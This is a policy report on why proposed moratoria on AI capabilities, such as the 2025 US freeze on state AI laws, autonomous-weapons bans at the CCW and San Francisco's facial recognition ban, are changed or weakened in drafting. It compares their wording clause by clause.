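# Moratoria on AI capabilities and why few survive drafting

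## What counts as a moratorium, and how a draft is changed

A moratorium on an AI capability is a temporary halt, set by law or agreement, on building or using a type of AI. Since 2013, governments, campaigners and researchers have proposed moratoria and permanent bans on police facial recognition, weapons that choose their own targets, the training of the most powerful models, and superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human ability across most tasks. These proposals often change a good deal between the first draft and the final text, sometimes through an edit of only a word or two.

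In the early hours of 21 November 2026, in Geneva, the member states of the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) considered a draft sentence under which they would "negotiate" an instrument on autonomous weapons, "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and by 3:30 "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the mention of prohibitions had been removed, according to Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*. The convention's 128 members decide by consensus, so one refusal was enough to block the original wording. They also postponed deciding whether the result will be binding, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026).

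### Halts, bans and licences

The terms "moratorium", "pause" and "ban" differ in how the prohibition ends, though headlines use them more or less interchangeably. A moratorium has a built-in end, either a date or a condition that lets the activity resume once it is met. A ban stands until someone repeals it. A conditional pause is a moratorium that ends when a condition is met, such as the existence of a regulator. This is called the lifting condition. If nobody can meet it, the conditional pause is a ban in practice.

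Licensing bans an activity by default and then permits it for one applicant at a time. For example, under Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, a US bill from late 2026, a developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). A licence allows only its holder to proceed, whereas a conditional pause ends for everyone once its condition is met.

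Exemptions and sunset clauses complicate what counts as a moratorium. An exemption excludes an actor, such as the police, or a purpose, such as national security, from a prohibition. A sunset clause ends a law on a set date unless the legislature renews it. A ban with a sunset clause is effectively a moratorium, and its supporters must find the votes to keep it, whereas opponents of a ban without one must find the votes to repeal it.

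Prohibitions also differ in what they restrict. A prohibition on a capability restricts what a system can do, such as a ban on building a superintelligence. A prohibition on a use restricts what someone does with a system. New Hampshire passed one in 2024 that bars state agencies from using live biometric identification for surveillance in public spaces without a warrant (Cantwell, 2025, *Summary of AI Moratorium Provisions and Impacts on State Laws*). A prohibition on an input restricts what a developer needs to build a system, such as chips, data centres or training runs. A cap on the computation used to train one model would be an example.

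Each target brings its own drafting problem. Capability is usually what people worry about, but nobody can measure it with confidence before the system exists. An inspector can count chips and calculations, but the count is only a proxy for what the finished model will do. Uses are easier to describe, and a court can recognise them, but a rule on use leaves the software installed and ready to run if the rule changes.

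### The parts of a prohibition

Drafters can change seven parts of a prohibition: its object (the thing forbidden), the actors it covers, its exemptions, its duration, the condition for lifting it, its penalty and its enforcer. An invented two-line rule on facial recognition shows how much each part matters. Facial recognition software matches a face to stored images, either to confirm one claimed identity (verification) or to find an unknown person (identification).

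> No public body may use facial recognition in a public place for three years or until a state regulator is in office, whichever is later. The attorney general must fine a body that does so $10,000 a day.

As it stands, the rule bars police from scanning a crowd and public libraries from checking members' faces at the door, but it allows supermarkets to do both.

| Part | Change to the wording | What the rule then does |
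|---|---|---|
| Object | "facial recognition" becomes "live facial recognition" | Police may not scan a crowd as it passes, but may film it and run the recording through the software an hour later. |
| Actors | "public body" becomes "city department" | The city's own police must stop. The county sheriff and the state police may carry on. |
| Exemptions | Add "except to investigate a serious crime" | Routine watching stays illegal, for as long as nobody stretches the word "serious". |
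| Duration | "three years" becomes "six months" | A state that appoints its regulator quickly can end the halt within the year. |
| Lifting condition | Delete "and after that until a state regulator is in office" | The halt ends after three years whether or not anyone is there to supervise what follows. |
| Penalty | "$10,000 a day" becomes "$100 a year" | The conduct is still illegal, but a police force can treat the fine as a fee. |
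| Enforcer | The attorney general gives way to any person whom the body scans, who may sue for the same sum | Thousands of people can enforce the rule, where before one official could. |

The change of enforcer would probably make the rule stricter, so redrafting does not always weaken a rule. Some changes are easier to spot than others. Most summaries of a bill will mention a new exemption, but they may omit a smaller fine and will almost certainly omit a definition in another clause. If the drafters define "facial recognition" elsewhere as identification only, the library may go back to checking faces at the door, even though both lines of the rule are unchanged.

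### Where texts change

Some texts change before anyone formally proposes them. When a draft leaks, opponents can attack it while its drafters can still disown it. In November 2025, news outlets published a leaked draft of a US executive order on state AI laws that would have set up a task force but not banned those laws, according to Roll Call's *Trump pledges executive action to counter state AI laws* (2025).

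In a legislature, most of the rewriting happens in committee, where members amend the bill clause by clause and sponsors trade wording for votes. A governor or president with a veto can usually only accept or reject the whole bill, so they influence its wording beforehand by threatening to veto it. In the European Union, the European Commission proposes a law, the European Parliament and the Council (the ministers of the member states) each adopt a position, and negotiators from the three institutions then bargain over a common text, mostly behind closed doors. They can therefore narrow a ban after the Parliament has voted for it. In a consensus conference such as the CCW, any state can block the text, so it drifts towards whatever the least willing state will accept.

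This report uses four terms for outcomes. "Enacted" means that a legislature, government or conference adopted the proposal in substance. "Weakened" means that it adopted the proposal but cut down its core. "Abandoned" means that the proposal fell before adoption, which includes bills that were vetoed. "Reversed" means that lawmakers adopted the proposal and later undid it. A moratorium that expires on schedule is not a reversal, because it ended as drafted. Enacted and weakened are the hardest to tell apart, and the distinction depends on the proposal's purpose. For example, a rule aimed at police surveillance keeps its core if it exempts searches for missing children, but not if it exempts criminal investigations.

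### The 2025 proposal to freeze state AI laws

The measure that American newspapers called "the AI moratorium" in 2025 would have paused the regulation of AI rather than AI itself. It should be kept separate from the other proposals because it would have had the opposite effect. On Cantwell's reading, it would have stopped states from enforcing laws such as New Hampshire's limit on live biometric surveillance.

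The freeze began in the House of Representatives in May 2025, as part of a large tax and budget bill, the One Big Beautiful Bill Act. It would have barred states for ten years from enforcing "any law or regulation regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems (quoted in Nextgov, *House budget bill would put 10-year pause on state AI regulation*, 2025). States could still have passed such laws, as Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, pointed out, but they would have had little reason to. *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks* (Alvarez, 2025) distinguishes this from ordinary federal preemption, which replaces state law with federal law. A moratorium suspends the states' power for a time and need not put anything in its place.

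Supporters of the freeze counted over a thousand AI-related measures across the country and argued that a company selling software nationally could not reasonably comply with fifty sets of rules. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, said the freeze was meant to help small firms succeed. Alvarez, who opposed it, granted that small firms' worries about cost might have some basis, but thought the largest companies stood to gain at least as much. Alvarez also objected that Congress was offering no federal protections in exchange.

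The wording then changed repeatedly over seven weeks. Before the House passed the bill by 215 votes to 214 on 22 May, the drafters rewrote the freeze to cover laws "limiting, restricting or otherwise regulating" AI "entered into interstate commerce". They also exempted state laws that carry criminal penalties, which a committee spokesperson linked to enforcing laws on child sexual abuse material, according to IAPP's *Proposed moratorium on state level AI regulation heads to US Senate*.

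Senate procedure forced a change in the penalty. Republicans were using budget reconciliation, which lets a bill pass without the usual 60 votes, but the Senate's Byrd rule bars provisions from such bills if their effect on the budget is merely incidental. Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Commerce Committee, therefore attached the freeze to federal broadband money. His first version also dropped the exemption for criminal laws. On 25 June, according to the Center for American Progress, the committee renamed the moratorium a "temporary pause" and tied it more closely to the funding.

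Cruz and Cantwell disagreed about how much money a state would lose if it did not comply. Cruz had first proposed to deny such states access to a $42 billion fund, but the revision restricted only their access to a new $500 million one, according to Reuters' *US Senate debates whether to adopt revised state AI regulation ban* (2025). Cantwell, in *Impacts of Section 0012 AI Moratorium Provisions on BEAD Funding*, answered that the new text still applied to the whole programme, because its conditions covered money spent under "this section", which meant the entire broadband statute. On her reading, Utah, which had no plans to ask for new money, could not have distributed the $317 million it already had without certifying that it would comply.

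The last redraft was for Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican senator who wanted to protect her state's ELVIS Act, which gives people rights over their own voices, including simulated ones. On 29 June she and Cruz agreed to halve the freeze to five years and to exempt laws on child online safety, child sexual abuse material and the use of a person's name, image or voice. A law was exempt only if it put no "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems. In *The AI Moratorium*, published that evening, Arnold and Bullock (2025) argued that this phrase probably cancelled the exemptions. The ELVIS Act falls almost entirely on AI companies, so its burden on AI is disproportionate more or less by design, and the comma before the phrase suggested that it applied to the whole list, not only the last item.

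The R Street Institute's *The Blackburn-Cruz AI Regulatory Pause Compromise Offers a Path Forward* disagreed, arguing that the exemptions only spelled out what the general wording already protected and that states were more likely to abuse them by regulating AI under another name. Arnold and Bullock's reading seems to fit the grammar better. They also expected that companies could sue to block enforcement, in which case an arguable reading would have been enough to keep a state in litigation.

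The deal collapsed within about two days. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the freeze, through an amendment from Blackburn and Cantwell whose operative text is "Strike section 40012." Only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voted against it, according to Inside Privacy's *Senate nixes state AI enforcement moratorium for now*, so Cruz voted to delete his own provision. The margin is therefore a poor measure of how many senators disliked the idea.

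Alvarez blames the failure on vague drafting and the contortions of reconciliation, and much in the successive texts supports that. But 17 Republican governors and 40 state attorneys general had opposed the freeze. Blackburn said she abandoned it because Congress had not yet passed its own protections for children and privacy, which better wording in the freeze could not have supplied.

The proposal counts as abandoned under the four-way classification, though its backers tried again. In December 2025 lawmakers refused to put similar language into the annual defence bill (Axios, *What Trump could do next on state AI laws*, 2025). In June 2026 Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft bill that would override state laws on the development of AI models, but not on their use, for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state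 laws*, 2026). Hashim and colleagues found that, as of 4 December 2026, none of the three main bills on frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models) would override stronger state laws, including one bill from Trahan.

### What the claim has to show

The claim that moratoria on AI rarely survive drafting combines two claims, either of which could be true without the other. The first is that few proposed moratoria are adopted with their core intact. The second is that they fail because of definitions, exemptions and other matters of wording, rather than because too few people with a vote wanted them.

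A list of famous failures cannot show how often moratoria fail. People tend to remember sweeping proposals with powerful opponents, while a narrow state rule that passes quietly gets little coverage. Alvarez mentions in a single sentence that New Hampshire and Oregon have both barred police from live biometric surveillance of public places without a warrant. A list compiled from headlines would include the 2025 freeze, which was never a halt on AI, and quite possibly miss both states.

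Most bills fail, including those that don't ban anything. Eleven AI bills cleared committee in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). One of them would have required developers of advanced AI to be transparent, report incidents and undergo outside audits. A stalled ban is therefore evidence about bans only if bans stall more often than bills like this one.

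Counting can err in the other direction too. A statute with "ban" in its title may exempt everyone it was meant to stop, so a fair count has to compare the first draft with the final text. Some of the best-known calls for a halt were open letters, which have no penalty clause or enforcer and are never put to a vote. If governments ignore such a letter, its failure was not caused by drafting.

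## Autonomous weapons from 2012 to 2021

A group of academics had campaigned against autonomous weapons since 2009, but the issue gained wide attention only in the six months from November 2012. That month, Human Rights Watch and a Harvard law clinic published *Losing Humanity*, which called for a ban on weapons that could choose and attack targets on their own. Two days later, the US Department of Defense issued rules on these weapons, the first such policy from any country, according to Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2012 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2013). By the end of April 2013, a UN expert had asked every state for a moratorium, and a new coalition, the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, had called for a permanent ban.

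### The Pentagon's directive

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once switched on, can "select and engage targets" without further help from its operator. It still counts as autonomous if somebody is watching and can stop it. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets that a person has already chosen.

Three kinds of systems could go through the Pentagon's ordinary approval process: semi-autonomous weapons, non-lethal systems such as radar jammers, and supervised autonomous weapons that defend crewed ships, vehicles or bases against attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle. The defensive weapons could not select people as targets. Two under secretaries and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff had to approve any other autonomous weapon before formal development began and again before it reached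 the troops. The deputy secretary could waive their review in cases of urgent military need, but not the legal review.

Readers disagreed about what the directive meant. Christof Heyns, the UN expert, praised it as "a form of moratorium". Gubrud (2012), in *DoD Directive on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, saw a presumption that the United States would build the weapons under certain guidelines. Steve Goose of Human Rights Watch told fellow campaigners that the Pentagon had committed not to acquire them for up to ten years. The directive contains no such commitment; ten years was how long it would stay in force if nobody renewed it. Gubrud's reading fits the text best, because the directive allowed a weapon once three officials agreed, which made it closer to a licensing scheme than to a moratorium.

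### What Heyns asked states to halt

In *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions*, Heyns (2013), an independent expert reporting to the UN Human Rights Council, recommended that the Council ask every state to declare its own moratorium. Each state would stop at least testing, producing, assembling, transferring, acquiring, deploying and using what he called lethal autonomous robotics. The moratoria were to last until states had agreed an international framework on the future of these weapons, with no set end date.

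Heyns probably left research and development off the list on purpose, because elsewhere he named both among the activities that arms treaties restrict, and he remarked that respect for scientific freedom discourages governments from regulating research. A company could therefore have designed an autonomous weapon during the moratorium but not tested it.

The moratorium would lift once governments agreed on a "framework", which could have been a ban or a set of rules permitting the weapons, so it did not prejudge whether they should be banned. But no state could meet this condition alone, and if governments never agreed, the halt would never end. There were also small errors. The recommendation to states cited paragraph 114, which proposes an expert panel, instead of paragraph 113, which lists the seven activities. UN News' *UN human rights expert urges global pause in creation of robots*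 omitted testing from its list of those activities.

Heyns took the case for the weapons seriously. Robots do not rape or kill out of panic or revenge. A robot can wait until somebody fires at it, so it need not shoot at a stranger who turns out to be a civilian, as a frightened soldier may. If machines came to obey the laws of war better than people do, commanders might have a duty to use them. But he doubted that a machine could tell a fighter in plain clothes from a civilian carrying a large piece of metal, or weigh likely civilian deaths against the military value of an attack. He also worried that nobody would be held responsible for a machine's mistakes, and that governments would go to war more readily if none of their own soldiers were at risk.

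Most of these worries could in principle fade as the technology improved, which is a good reason for a temporary halt. The exception was Heyns's question of whether it is inherently wrong for a machine to decide whom to kill. He wrote that if it is, no level of technical competence could justify using such a machine. That argument supports a ban rather than a moratorium.

### From a moratorium to a treaty

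At its launch in London on 23 April 2013, the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots demanded an international treaty that would pre-emptively ban the development, production and use of fully autonomous weapons (*Urgent Action Needed to Ban Fully Autonomous Weapons*, 2013). The proposed ban covered development, which Heyns's moratorium did not cover, and included no condition for lifting it. The campaign also backed his moratorium, but only as a first step.

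Governments gave their views on 30 May, when Heyns presented his report to the Council. *Report on outreach on the UN report on ‘lethal autonomous robotics’* (Wareham, 2013) transcribes what two dozen states said. Sierra Leone endorsed the moratorium, and so did Cuba from the floor, although its written statement had not mentioned one. Pakistan went further and asked for an international ban, arguing that drones had shown how hard it is to restrict a weapon once armies are using it. Another weakness of a national moratorium is that each government can end its own whenever it likes.

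Britain said that existing law was sufficient and that it would not support a ban. Britain, the United States and the European Union all argued that the Human Rights Council was the wrong place to discuss the laws of war, and France and Brazil suggested the CCW. The Council never adopted the moratorium, so it counts as abandoned. No state had tried to amend its wording.

The CCW was attractive partly because it is a framework treaty to which members can add protocols on particular weapons, so a ban would not need a new treaty. In 2013 its 117 members included the United States, China, Israel, Russia, South Korea and Britain, the countries that campaigners thought were furthest ahead in autonomous weapons. France argued that it was the best place to bring together legal, technical and military expertise. Angela Kane, the UN's disarmament chief in 2013, said in 2018 remarks published by the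 Carnegie Council that the CCW's consensus rule was "clearly important" to member states, since the UN General Assembly decides by majority. Campaigners accepted the venue and hoped for a sixth protocol, but said they would support action in any forum (Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, *Nations agree to take on killer robots!*, 2013).

The French ambassador, Jean-Hugues Simon-Michel, proposed a three-day meeting of experts, and the members extended it to four, according to Reaching Critical Will (2013), a group that monitors disarmament talks. In April Heyns had wanted states to "declare and implement" a halt, but on 15 November they agreed only to "discuss the questions related to emerging technologies" in this area (quoted in the Arms Control Association's *Meeting Set to Discuss Autonomous Arms* (2013)). The chair would write up the meeting on his own responsibility, so the members would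 not have to agree to anything.

The talks moved slowly. Experts met informally in 2014, 2015 and 2016, and a formal group of government experts took over in 2017. Members had to cancel the group's first session because some of them, chiefly Brazil, had not paid their dues. Support for a pre-emptive ban rose from 14 states in 2016 to 26 by April 2018.

### "Fully autonomous" and "select and engage"

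The campaign had put off defining fully autonomous weapons. At its founding conference, the workshop on legal matters thought a definition was premature because negotiators usually settle definitions last, according to Wareham's *Report of the NGO Conference on the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots* (2013). Another workshop easily agreed that people should control attacks but struggled to say where control ends. Its members saw the value of even a highly autonomous gun that shoots down missiles heading for a ship. They also worried that any line they drew would seem to approve of whatever fell outside it.

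Campaigners and the Pentagon defined autonomous weapons in almost the same words, as weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention. But the campaign said that such weapons did not yet exist, while the American delegate told the Human Rights Council that the Aegis and Patriot air defences, in service for decades, met the basic definition in Heyns's report. They differed because campaigners relied on the word "fully" to exclude existing defences, without having defined it.

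Heyns tried to distinguish autonomous machines from automatic ones. An automatic machine, such as a household appliance, works in a structured and predictable setting, whereas an autonomous one can work in open and changing surroundings. He also doubted that human supervision always provides effective control, because a person who could in theory override a weapon is in practice out of the loop if the weapon makes decisions in nanoseconds.

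### Control and judgment

Because the weapons were so hard to define, many delegates preferred to define the human role. "Meaningful human control" became the usual phrase. South China Morning Post's *UN urges freeze on robot weapons* quotes Heyns in May 2013 saying that people should "retain meaningful control over weapons of war". Campaigners wanted such control over every individual attack, and the word "meaningful" was meant to exclude token human involvement. Richard Moyes of Article 36, a British group that helped to found the campaign, said that somebody who presses a button whenever a red light comes on is not adding much. However, the campaign also listed the meaning of "meaningful control" among the subjects that needed research.

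The United States preferred the wording of its directive, which requires weapons to be designed so that the people in charge can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" whenever a weapon uses force. Judgment can come well before an attack, for instance when an officer decides to send the weapon, while "control" suggests some hold over it afterwards. The word "appropriate" sets no minimum, and the requirement covers only the weapon's design, not how much judgment people must exercise in a given strike. The Pentagon kept the phrase when it rewrote the directive in 2023, and Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised it for leaving the ambiguity in place.

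The American wording has some merit. A ship's crew under attack from a dozen missiles cannot approve each shot, and a rule requiring them to would get them killed. A flexible standard can require more human involvement where civilians are nearby and less at sea. Its weakness is that each government would decide for itself what was appropriate.

### China's five characteristics

*China's Strategic Ambiguity and Shifting Approach to Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Kania, 2018) describes how China's position shifted between 2016 and 2018. In December 2016, China supported a binding protocol like the one on blinding lasers. On 13 April 2018, its delegation said it wanted to negotiate a protocol banning fully autonomous lethal weapons, but stressed that the ban should cover only their use, so production could continue. The same day, the Chinese air force released details of a competition for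 autonomous drone swarms.

A few days earlier, China had submitted a paper that listed five characteristics of these weapons. They are lethal, they act without any human intervention or control during the entire task, and nobody can stop them once they have started. They also kill and maim "regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets", and they learn from their surroundings, so that their abilities grow beyond what people expected.

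Hardly any army would want a weapon that it could not switch off and that attacked at random. The laws of war already forbid indiscriminate weapons, so a treaty on these terms would have prohibited very little. Kania pointed out that a failsafe, or an ability to tell legitimate targets from others, would take a weapon outside the definition, and that a ban might implicitly legitimise everything left out. The Chinese military's own 2011 dictionary defined an "artificial intelligence weapon" much more broadly, as one that uses AI to pursue, distinguish and destroy enemy targets automatically. China's stated reason for caution was that the talks should not impede AI development, but a ban on use alone would have met most of that concern.

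Three weapons that existed well before the talks show how far apart the definitions were: the buried landmine, the US Navy's Phalanx and Israel's Harpy. The Phalanx is a gun that detects, tracks and fires on incoming missiles and aircraft. The Harpy is a loitering munition, a type of drone. It circles over an area until it detects an enemy radar, then dives into it.

| Test | Landmine | Phalanx gun | Harpy drone |
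|---|---|---|---|
| "Fully autonomous", as campaigners used it in 2013 | Probably outside, since it reacts to pressure and chooses nothing. | Outside. Campaigners thought such guns acceptable. | Uncertain. It finds its own target, yet campaigners said that no such weapon existed. |
| Selects and engages targets (US directive) | Outside. The Pentagon excluded mines by name. | Inside, but allowed for defending a crewed ship. | Inside, unless the operator has already picked the radar. |
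| Meaningful human control | Fails. Whoever laid it has no say in who steps on it. | Probably passes, if the crew have time to intervene. | Depends on how large an area it searches, and for how long. |
| Appropriate levels of human judgment | Does not apply, because the directive excludes mines. | Passes. | Passes if senior officials think the level appropriate. |
| China's five characteristics | Outside, because it cannot learn. | Outside. The crew can switch it off. | Outside. It attacks radars and nothing else. |

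The landmine comes closer than the other two to China's description. It kills without anyone's involvement, nobody can call it off from a distance, and it does not distinguish a soldier from a child. It falls outside the description only because it cannot learn. The Harpy is the hardest case for everyone else, since its operator chooses the area and the type of target but not necessarily the target itself. Much of what campaigners feared from future weapons was already true of the Harpy, though it attacked equipment rather than people.

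### The precedent of blinding lasers

Supporters of a ban had a precedent within the CCW. In 1995 its members adopted a fourth protocol, which forbids using laser weapons specifically designed to blind people permanently, or transferring them to anyone. It does not mention developing, making or stockpiling them. It also does not cover blinding as a side effect of the legitimate use of lasers, including lasers aimed at optical equipment. Armies could therefore keep the lasers they used to measure distances and guide bombs.

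Goose, who had worked on the 1995 protocol, attributed its success to people's revulsion at weapons built to blind, and he expected them to feel the same about machines that decide to kill. The exclusions probably helped too, because they let states give up one weapon and keep the rest of the technology.

France and Germany raised a common objection in 2017, that a prohibition on autonomous weapons was premature because the weapons did not yet exist. Critics replied that states had banned blinding lasers before anyone had fully developed them. States also adopted the laser protocol under the same convention and the same consensus rule, so that precedent also answers the common objection that the rule makes a ban impossible.

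The comparison is weaker when it comes to the weapons themselves. A blinding laser has one purpose, which a drafter can describe in a line, but autonomy is a feature that engineers can add to almost any weapon. Heyns observed that autonomous weapons combine many technologies, most of which have other uses, and cited experts who thought a rule should address intent or use rather than the technology. No army saw blinding people as its future, but Goose conceded that advanced militaries saw greater autonomy as theirs, and that the campaign was trying to stop "a new method of warfare" and not merely a new weapon.

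Compliance would also be harder to check than it is for blinding lasers. Eye injuries are evidence that a blinding laser was used, but the wreckage of a drone strike may not show whether a person chose the target. Campaigners expected opponents to argue that an army could load the software that makes a weapon autonomous at the last minute. They replied that other treaties offered models for verification, but did not say which would suit software.

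The 1995 protocol also supports the campaign's demand less than campaigners implied. It shows that states will give up using and selling a weapon, but not that they will stop developing one. China's proposal, though narrow, was closer to the protocol on that point.

A more limited ban might have fitted the precedent better. Kahn (2021) reports in *The world just blew a ‘historic opportunity’ to stop killer robots* that Max Tegmark, a physicist, and Stuart Russell, an AI researcher, proposed prohibiting autonomous weapons below a certain size or weight that mainly target individual people. Terrorists could use swarms of such drones for mass murder, so Russia and the United States had their own reasons to keep them rare. Inspectors can also check a weight limit. Noel Sharkey, a roboticist and spokesman for the campaign, called the proposal a fringe view and said that large autonomous aircraft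 worried campaigners just as much.

### The 2021 review conference

Opposition had hardened by 2018. That year Australia, Israel, Russia, South Korea and the United States "strongly opposed any work aimed at a new treaty, political declaration" or other new measure, according to UNA-UK, a British association that supports the United Nations. This suggests that definitions alone did not cause the deadlock, because a political declaration is not binding and can use vague terms, yet the five countries opposed that too. Britain had also rejected a ban at the first debate, before the argument over definitions was under way.

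Kahn cites a 2021 UN report, which found that a Turkish-made drone, the Kargu-2, had probably tracked and targeted fleeing fighters in Libya. If that account was right, a ban on autonomous weapons could no longer be wholly pre-emptive.

The CCW held its sixth review conference in Geneva in December 2021. Ecuador had argued beforehand that it was unclear how the laws of war applied to autonomous weapons, and that a binding instrument would best clarify this (Human Rights Watch, 2021). After the conference, Human Rights Watch (2021) reported that a majority of countries had called for negotiations on a binding instrument to ensure meaningful human control over the use of force. Austria and New Zealand were among those that wanted a total ban.

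Kahn names the United States, Russia, Britain, India and Israel as opponents of any legally binding restrictions. Klare (2022), in *Conference Makes No Progress on Robotic Weapons*, puts most of the responsibility on Russia and the United States, which preferred a code of conduct. The expert group had reportedly made good progress on what a ban might contain, but Russia and other opponents kept it from submitting a report on its work.

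The conference gave the group ten more days of meetings in 2022 to "consider proposals and elaborate, by consensus, possible measures". The majority had wanted to negotiate a binding instrument. The text instead used "elaborate", the same verb that would replace "negotiate" in Geneva five years later, and "possible measures", which could mean a code of conduct or nothing at all. The words "by consensus" repeated a rule that already applied. Supporters of a treaty did keep one phrase, which let the group take account of the convention's existing protocols. Those protocols are binding law and include one on blinding lasers.

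The American representative called the result "a dream mandate" because it ruled nothing out. Campaigners objected to it for the same reason. The treaty had not moved from discussion to drafting, so its definition could not yet have caused it to fail.

Brazil, Chile and Mexico said at the close that they were willing to seek a treaty elsewhere. One option was the General Assembly, which can decide by majority, and supporters did turn to it after 2021. Another was for a sympathetic government to host separate negotiations, as Canada had done for landmines and Norway for cluster munitions. Robert Trager, a political scientist who attended the Geneva talks, doubted that this would work. He told Kahn that governments had known from experience what they were giving up with mines and cluster bombs, but did not yet know what autonomous weapons could do. A country that expected a rival to acquire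 them, he said, would be reluctant to go without. Pakistan, one of the earliest supporters of a ban, took the position that it would need autonomous weapons to counter India's unless a treaty covered every country.

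## City bans on facial recognition in 2019 and 2020

On 14 May 2019 San Francisco's Board of Supervisors voted to ban the police and other city departments from using facial recognition, the first such ban in an American city. The vote needed just a majority, unlike a decision at the CCW, and the ban restricted only the city's own officials.

The ban was one clause in the Stop Secret Surveillance Ordinance, which Supervisor Aaron Peskin had introduced in January. The rest of the ordinance covered other surveillance technology, such as licence-plate readers and gunshot detectors, which departments could still buy and use if the board first approved a written policy. Matt Cagle, a lawyer at the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), helped draft the ordinance, according to *San Francisco Bans Facial-Recognition Tools for Its Police and Other City Departments* (Mehrotra, 2019).

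### The San Francisco ordinance, clause by clause

The San Francisco Board of Supervisors' *Administrative Code* (2019) defines face recognition technology as a fully or partly automated process that "assists in identifying or verifying" someone from their face. Because of the word "assists", the definition includes software that only suggests possible matches to a detective. It does not distinguish between live cameras and recordings, so police could not film a crowd and search the footage later. It excludes software that guesses a person's age, sex or mood without identifying them.

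The ban applied to every city official, department, board and commission, including the police, but not to companies, residents or federal agencies. The district attorney and the sheriff could exempt themselves when investigating or prosecuting by certifying in writing that a particular technology was necessary. They also had to explain how the law would obstruct their work, or declare that even explaining would obstruct it. The board could then hold a hearing and ask them to attend, but the ordinance gave it no power to overrule them.

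Departments could not "obtain, retain, access, or use" the technology or any information that came from it. The restriction on information mattered because a detective could otherwise ask someone else to run a search. A shop could give police its security video, but police could not ask the shop to match a face in it. Police who received a match by accident, without asking for it, complied with the law if they recorded it in an annual report.

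The ordinance was less clear about whether the ban applied in emergencies. Another clause allowed departments to use surveillance technology for up to seven days, without following the rest of the chapter, when somebody was in imminent danger of death or serious injury. But the ban began with the words "Notwithstanding the provisions of this Chapter", so it probably applied even then.

Enforcement was fairly weak. Anyone could sue for a court order but not for damages, and only after giving the city written notice and 30 days to correct the violation. The court had to award legal fees to a plaintiff who won.

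### Lobbying and the vote

An early draft from the San Francisco Board of Supervisors was harsher. Knowingly using city-owned surveillance technology in breach of the law would have been a misdemeanour, which the district attorney could prosecute. The draft banned "Face Recognition Technology" but left that term undefined and defined "face recognition" instead.

The Rules Committee corrected the term and deleted the misdemeanour on 6 May, according to the committee's version from the San Francisco Board of Supervisors. It also exempted federally regulated facilities at the airport and the port, and added the rule on accidental matches. One change made the text stricter by requiring the certificate from the district attorney or sheriff to name the technology and be open to the public.

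The police department had proposed amendments after talking to other departments, neighbourhood watch groups and businesses. Lee Hepner, an aide to Peskin, said the office had incorporated some of them, according to Police Magazine's *San Francisco Could Ban Use of Facial Recognition by Law Enforcement* (2019). None of the committee's changes, whether or not the police had requested them, allowed the police to search for a face.

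The full board of supervisors hardly discussed the ban, according to KQED's *San Francisco Bans Police, Municipal Use of Facial Recognition Technology* (2019). They argued about the paperwork required by the rest of the law. Catherine Stefani, a former prosecutor, asked whether officers would have to leave the streets to write policies, and a police commander said the work would take two to four employees, according to notes in *Surveillance Legislation* (2019), a memo from the technology-industry group sf.citi. Sharing a bill with these more expensive requirements probably helped the ban. The board gave departments 180 days instead of 120 to submit policies for equipment they already had, and let them keep using it in the meantime. The only edit to the ban that day fixed a cross-reference, according to the San Francisco Board of Supervisors' *Meeting Minutes* (2019).

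Stefani cast the only vote against the ordinance, which passed its first reading 8 to 1 with two supervisors absent. It passed the final vote 10 to 1 a week later. On 4 June the board passed a version with a small correction by the same margin, and Mayor London Breed let it become law without signing it. The ban counts as enacted on the report's four-way scale because, although it lost a penalty, it still stopped the police from doing what its supporters feared.

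### The phones

Some city-issued devices had facial recognition built in, Biometric Update reported in late 2019. The ban's definition of the technology covered verification, which includes unlocking a phone by face. The ban also applied to obtaining and retaining the technology, so a department that owned such a phone could be breaking the law even if its employee had turned the feature off.

Separating verification from identification would have avoided most of this. If the definition had covered only "a process that compares a face with stored images of many people to find out whose it is", the ban would still have prohibited detectives from searching a database of police photographs and departments from scanning crowds for wanted people. Unlocking a phone would have been legal, because the software only checks whether the face belongs to the owner.

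The narrower definition would still cover some phones, because they sort their owner's photographs by who is in them, which is identification. It also leaves a loophole, since a detective with a short list of suspects could compare a face with each of them in turn and claim that every comparison was a verification. A drafter could close it by excluding verification only when the person being checked has asked for it, as someone does when unlocking a phone.

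In December 2019 the board voted 11 to 0 for an amendment that kept the definition but let departments possess devices with built-in facial recognition if they could not delete the feature, needed the device for other essential work and never used the feature. A city employee could therefore carry a phone with facial recognition but still had to unlock it with a passcode. Before buying such a device, the department and the city's purchaser each had to make written findings, including that no version was available without the feature. Each department also had to certify its compliance every year.

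The San Francisco Board of Supervisors' amendment also narrowed the ban in a way that had little to do with owning phones. The original text covered all facial recognition and any information obtained from it, while the new text covers only facial recognition "on City-issued software or a City-issued product or device" and information obtained from that. The phrase was presumably meant to exempt employees' personal phones, but read literally, it also lets a detective ask another agency to run a search on that agency's own computers. Either reading is arguable, because the rule on accidental matches suggests that police may not make such requests. If they could, there would be no need to excuse a match that arrived by accident.

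| Part of the ban | Early draft | As passed in mid-2019 | After December 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definition | Identifying or verifying someone by face | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Technology covered | All facial recognition | All facial recognition | Only on software and devices that the city issues |
| Owning a device with the feature built in | Illegal | Illegal | Legal if nobody uses the feature and other conditions are met |
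| Matches received by accident | Illegal | Legal if the department did not ask and keeps a record | Unchanged |
| Criminal penalty | Misdemeanour | None | None |
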